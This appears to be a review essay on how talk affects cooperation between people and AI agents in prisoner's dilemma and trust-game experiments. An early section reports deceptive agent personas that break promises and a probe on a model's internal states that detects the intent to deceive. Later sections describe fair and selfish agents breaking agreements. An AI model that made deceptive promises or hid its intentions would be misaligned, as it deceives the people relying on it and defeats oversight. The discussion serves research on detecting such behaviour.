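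These results all come from one small model, and its personas don't always behave as their names suggest. Two benevolent agents earned only 1.90 points each per round in the prisoner's dilemma, closer to the payoff for mutual defection than for mutual cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, the same model cooperated nearly 100 percent of the time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so its behaviour depends heavily on the set-up. The silent games also didn't replace the messages with irrelevant text, and Buscemi and colleagues' results show that extra text alone can change what agents do. A larger model might notice broken promises sooner or lie more skilfully.

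### Track records and internal states

An agent has no face to read and can say anything without losing points, so a partner needs other evidence of whether it will cooperate. The obvious candidate is its track record, because an agent can build a cooperative record only by cooperating, which means giving up points each time it could have exploited a partner.

But a record describes how an agent behaved under the instructions it had at the time. An operator can let an agent build a good record and then rewrite its prompt, or replace an agent that has a bad record with a new one under another name. A partner would need some assurance that the agent it meets still uses the same model and instructions.

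Current agents also make poor use of partners' records. In CoopEval, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

Researchers can also inspect a model's internal states, which they can't do with a human partner. Tirapongprasert and colleagues recorded Gemma's internal states at the moment a deceptive agent stated its action, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use these recordings to tell whether the agent meant to cooperate. They looked only at rounds in which the agent had promised to cooperate.

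The probe's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen kept promise above a randomly chosen broken one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.00. A classifier that read only the messages scored 0.65, and one that used the persona, earlier actions and other facts from the prompt scored 0.76. Predictions based on the agent's private reasoning scored 0.50, no better than chance.

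The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the agent meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises. The researchers also took the reading just as the agent stated its action, so the probe may have detected the word the agent was about to write rather than a plan to deceive. A partner needs a warning earlier, when the agent makes its promise, and the experiment didn't test whether the probe could give one then.

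A company that wanted to probe a competitor's agent would need access to its internal states, which few operators would give. A third party that both sides trust would probably have to run the test and confirm that the agent it tested is the one that later plays. For now, the probe shows that information about whether an agent will cooperate exists in the internal states of one small model, which its partner couldn't see.

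## People talking with AI agents

When a person talks with an AI agent before a social dilemma, only the partner differs from experiments between people. The person can still feel guilty, dislike breaking a promise or feel closer to the partner after talking. If talking raises the person's cooperation as much as it would with a human partner, its effect on people doesn't depend on the partner being human.

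The proposed mechanisms lead to different predictions for a person paired with an AI agent. Coordination should work as usual if the person believes the AI will do what it says. Guilt aversion should be weaker if the person doubts that a machine can be disappointed, and group identity should be weaker if they see the machine as an outsider. Commitment to one's word could be as strong as usual or weaker, depending on whether the person thinks a promise to a machine counts.

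### One chat with GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants at two British universities each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs (37, 30, 17 and 0) and the 0.8 chance of another round matched the earlier example. Most participants knowingly played against GPT-5.2, while a comparison group played against other people. The software reset the AI before each game, so it remembered nothing from earlier games.

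| Partner | Chat | Participants | People's own cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | once before each game | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

One conversation with an AI agent raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points. Chatting before every round instead of just once added less than one point. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, where people chatted with each other, it added about 11 points.

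The AI cooperated in the first round of 89 to 100 percent of games, whether or not it could chat, so the increase in first-round cooperation with chat came from people. Without chat, 50 to 65 percent of people cooperated in the first round, depending on the game, compared with 85 to 93 percent when they could chat before every round.

Many of the people who couldn't chat earned less than they could have. GPT-5.2 mostly behaved as if it were playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last choice. Always cooperating earns an expected 150 points per game against either tit-for-tat or grim trigger, while always defecting earns only 105, so even a selfish person should cooperate with this AI. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 percent of people without chat always defected, presumably because they didn't expect the AI to respond as it did. The estimate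 for people with chat was between 2 and 6 percent.

A conversation could correct this mistake without changing anyone's motives, because the AI described its plan in detail. In its messages before a game, it made a commitment 98 percent of the time, threatened to respond to defection 96 percent of the time and discussed the payoffs 78 percent of the time. People who chatted with each other typically wrote only two words, and just 3 percent of their messages contained a rule for playing the game.

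Anwar and Georgalos conclude that talking with an AI works only through coordination. They argue that more chat didn't help because the AI follows its stated rule and rarely defects first, leaving little for further conversation to repair. The results fit this well, though they don't rule out that some people also felt bound by what they had told the AI.

The comparisons are imperfect because the participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those who played it in silence and those who played other people were in Birmingham. A difference between the two groups of students is unlikely to explain a gain of 35 points, but it could matter for the comparison between AI and human partners, where the gap in people's own cooperation was 8 points (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Human pairs also had only 40 seconds to chat before each round, while people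 chatting with the AI had 120 seconds.

An earlier version of the paper shows that the result depends on the comparison group. In March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos had 126 participants chat with the AI and compared them with Dvorak and Fehrler's human pairs. Cooperation with the AI levelled off at around 82 percent, while cooperation between people had become almost complete, so they concluded that people didn't trust the AI as they trust each other. They later ran human pairs of their own, which cooperated less than people did with the AI.

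### Strategies, promises and threats

When people could chat before every round, they seemed to play differently against the AI than against each other. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 percent of people cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15 percent with another person. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy between people, at 40 percent, but nobody seemed to use it against the AI. The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the one in unconditional cooperation is less certain (p = 0.062).

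These estimates are hard to interpret because unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat players and grim-trigger players all cooperate until somebody defects. In the games with chat before every round, only 16 percent of rounds against the AI came after a defection, compared with 29 percent of rounds between people.

The AI also gave people few reasons to retaliate. Cooperation broke down in 32 percent of its games with repeated chat, and in 95 percent of those games the person defected first. So people may look like unconditional cooperators only because the AI seldom defected first.

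The paper also reports that people and the AI, taken together, kept their promises to cooperate in 94 to 98 percent of cases but carried out only 50 percent of their threats to punish. These figures mainly describe the AI, GPT-5.2, because it wrote nearly all of the statements. People made at most about 14 of the 108 threats that the researchers could check. GPT-5.2 usually cooperated after promising to do so if its partner did, but it often forgave a defection that it had threatened to punish.

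Some of those threats may not have been bluffs either. The researchers checked whether an AI that sent a message after its partner had defected went on to defect in the next round. But an AI that writes "if you defect again, I'll defect too" and then cooperates in the next round hasn't broken its word.

Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people feel bound by promises even when they make them to a machine. The machine's own promises are not evidence for this, and people stated a rule for the game only 26 times in the repeated chats with the AI. They followed it 22 times, which is consistent with the suggestion, but 26 cases are too few to confirm it.

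### Less cooperation with machines

Many earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls this finding recurrent but notes that the effects of AI on cooperation depend on the game and its rules. It also reports that people are more willing to exploit machines and feel less guilty about it. For example, Upadhyaya and Galizzi's *In bot we trust?* (2023) found that people returned less to bots than to humans in a one-shot trust game with 539 participants.

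Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty among people who could chat, and they say that the penalty disappears with communication. But they had no human pairs that played without chat, so they can't tell whether there was a penalty without it, or whether chat helps more with an AI than with a person.

Their game also made cooperating with the AI the best choice for a selfish person. In a one-shot game, talk can help only if the person is somewhat averse to exploiting the AI or to breaking a promise to it. *People are highly cooperative with large language models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025), which Anwar and Georgalos cite, found that communication raises cooperation with language models in one-shot games too. At least some people must therefore care about more than their own payoff when they face an AI.

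### Agents with a fair persona

How much people care seems to depend on how the AI behaves. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, after the two had exchanged four messages. The partner was either another student or an agent running on GPT-4, with one of three personas:

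- A cooperative agent aimed to help its human partner.
- A selfish agent cared only about its own payoff.
- A fair agent balanced its own interest against the collective interest, with slightly more weight on its own.

The prompts didn't tell the agents whether to cooperate or whether to keep agreements.

When students knew they were playing a machine, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other students (d = −0.11, not significant). They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents and almost a full standard deviation less with selfish ones.

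All three kinds of agent often agreed with people to cooperate, and the fair agents did so more often than pairs of students. Cooperative agents always kept these agreements, fair agents broke them occasionally, and selfish agents broke them often. People broke agreements more often with agents than with other people, but less often with fair agents than with the other two kinds.

Students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than people, and these agents almost always cooperated, so the students who defected on them were probably not afraid of being cheated. In the model used earlier, these students would have a high $p$ but a $k$ too low to stop them from exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate.

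The fair agents were machines too, so a general lack of guilt towards machines can't explain why they did better. Wang and colleagues argue that people respond to partners who are willing to cooperate but stop when others don't, as people tend to do. Participants who had faced fair agents gave the highest estimates of how many others had cooperated. Those who had faced cooperative agents were split between expecting others to return the agents' cooperation and expecting them to exploit it. These estimates predicted people's own cooperation better than anything else in the survey, but participants gave them after playing and may have assumed that others had acted as they had.

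People cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. But these agents also differed from the others in what they wrote and how they reasoned, so the result doesn't show that breaking promises makes an agent more persuasive. To test that, researchers would have to vary how often an agent breaks its promises while keeping its messages the same.

Another possibility is that students, despite knowing that each partner was new, thought of the "intelligent machines" across all ten games as a single opponent that would respond to how they played. A selfish player would then have reason to be kind to an opponent that sometimes retaliates, but could safely exploit one that always cooperates.

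The main results were the same when the instructions said only that partners were "intelligent machines or humans", so the machine label alone probably doesn't explain why the cooperative agents did badly. However, students may have guessed whether their partner was a machine.

A purely cooperative AI doesn't always do so badly. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80 percent of participants proposed cooperation, committed to it and then cooperated if their partner did the same from one trial to the next, whether the partner was a person or an AI. People who will meet their partner again have a selfish reason to keep an agreement, and the Chinese students had no such reason.

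### Machines that could only send preset messages

A machine can benefit from talk without fluent language. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) studied a learning algorithm that cooperated well with copies of itself. It reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30 percent of rounds across four games, though pairs of people also often failed to cooperate.

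The researchers then gave the algorithm a fixed list of messages. The algorithm switches between several built-in strategies, and each strategy came with messages describing its aim. The partner's last proposal also affected which strategy the algorithm chose. The messages, some of which Neuroscience News quotes, included "I accept your last proposal" and "You will pay for that!"

In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma, with each other or with the algorithm. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both among people and between people and the algorithm. The algorithm sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and people sent more praise. Participants still rated the two as equally clear about their intentions.

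The computer hid the partner's identity, and many participants couldn't tell the algorithm from a person. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's words can influence people who don't know they are dealing with a machine. It can't show whether the effect would persist if people were told, although with GPT-5.2 it did.

The algorithm's messages described what it planned to do, so its partners could rely on them. But a sizable share of people broke some of their commitments, and many abandoned cooperation after it had started, which almost always cost them money. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as well as pairs of machines if the people had avoided both mistakes.

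### When ChatGPT writes a person's promise

In all these experiments, the AI was the partner. *Trust in times of AI* (Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, 2023) instead tests what happens when a person can send messages written by an AI. In the study, 1,082 people played Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game online. In one version, the decider could write his own message to the recipient or pick one of five promises that ChatGPT had written. Recipients knew that these promises were available.

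| Messages the decider could send | Deciders who promised | Deciders who shared | Recipients who opted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% | 42% |
| Own words | 56% | 66% | 56% |
| Own words or a ChatGPT promise | 82% | 76% | 51% |

Offering deciders promises written by ChatGPT led many more of them to make a promise, and nine out of ten who promised used ChatGPT's words. They kept those promises 78 percent of the time, about the same as people who had written their own (79 percent). The researchers had expected less trustworthy people to let ChatGPT write their promises, but found no sign of that.

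This bears on whether a promise binds people or only reveals who would have shared anyway. If promises only revealed who would share, making them easier to send should have drawn in less generous people and lowered the share of promises kept. That share didn't fall, and overall sharing rose by 10 points, though the increase is only just significant (p = 0.050). People can apparently feel bound by words they didn't write, as long as they chose to send them. Charness and Dufwenberg's ready-made promise had much less effect, perhaps because it was a single bare statement, while ChatGPT's promises gave reasons and varied in tone.

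Recipients were somewhat more sceptical of promises when deciders could use ChatGPT's. Of those who received a promise, 57 percent opted in, compared with 62 percent when deciders had to write their own. When ChatGPT's promises were available but the decider sent nothing, only 28 percent opted in, although this group had just 32 people. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the two versions with messages. Bogliacino and colleagues conclude that the extra promises and the lower trust in them roughly cancelled out.

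### Why two AI agents may respond differently

People respond to an AI's words mainly because they use them to predict what the AI will do. The evidence is strongest for repeated games, where people who believe what the AI says earn more by cooperating. In one-shot games, people can gain by exploiting an AI whose words they believe, and the experiment with personas suggests they exploit it more readily when it always gives way.

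None of this shows that an AI's messages would affect another AI in the same way. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the choices that changed were the person's. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98 percent of games without chat, so messages could hardly increase its cooperation. Two such agents might well cooperate without messages. But in CoopEval, GPT-5.2 almost always defected in a one-shot game when told to maximise its points, and a partner's promise would give it no reason to cooperate.

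Crandall and colleagues also tested machines against each other. Without messages, two copies of their algorithm cooperated as often as two people who could exchange messages. Messages made the copies cooperate even more consistently. But the researchers had built the algorithm to announce its real plans and consider its partner's proposals, and language-model agents may not do either.

How much agents gain from talking to each other also depends on the model. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups whose agents all ran on the same model cooperated 59 percent of the time without communication and 92 percent when everyone could read the messages. Grok agents went from 4.5 to 95 percent, but Qwen agents reached only 62 percent even with every form of communication available. Cooperation among Gemini agents fell from 55.5 to 31.5 percent when they could send only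 private messages.
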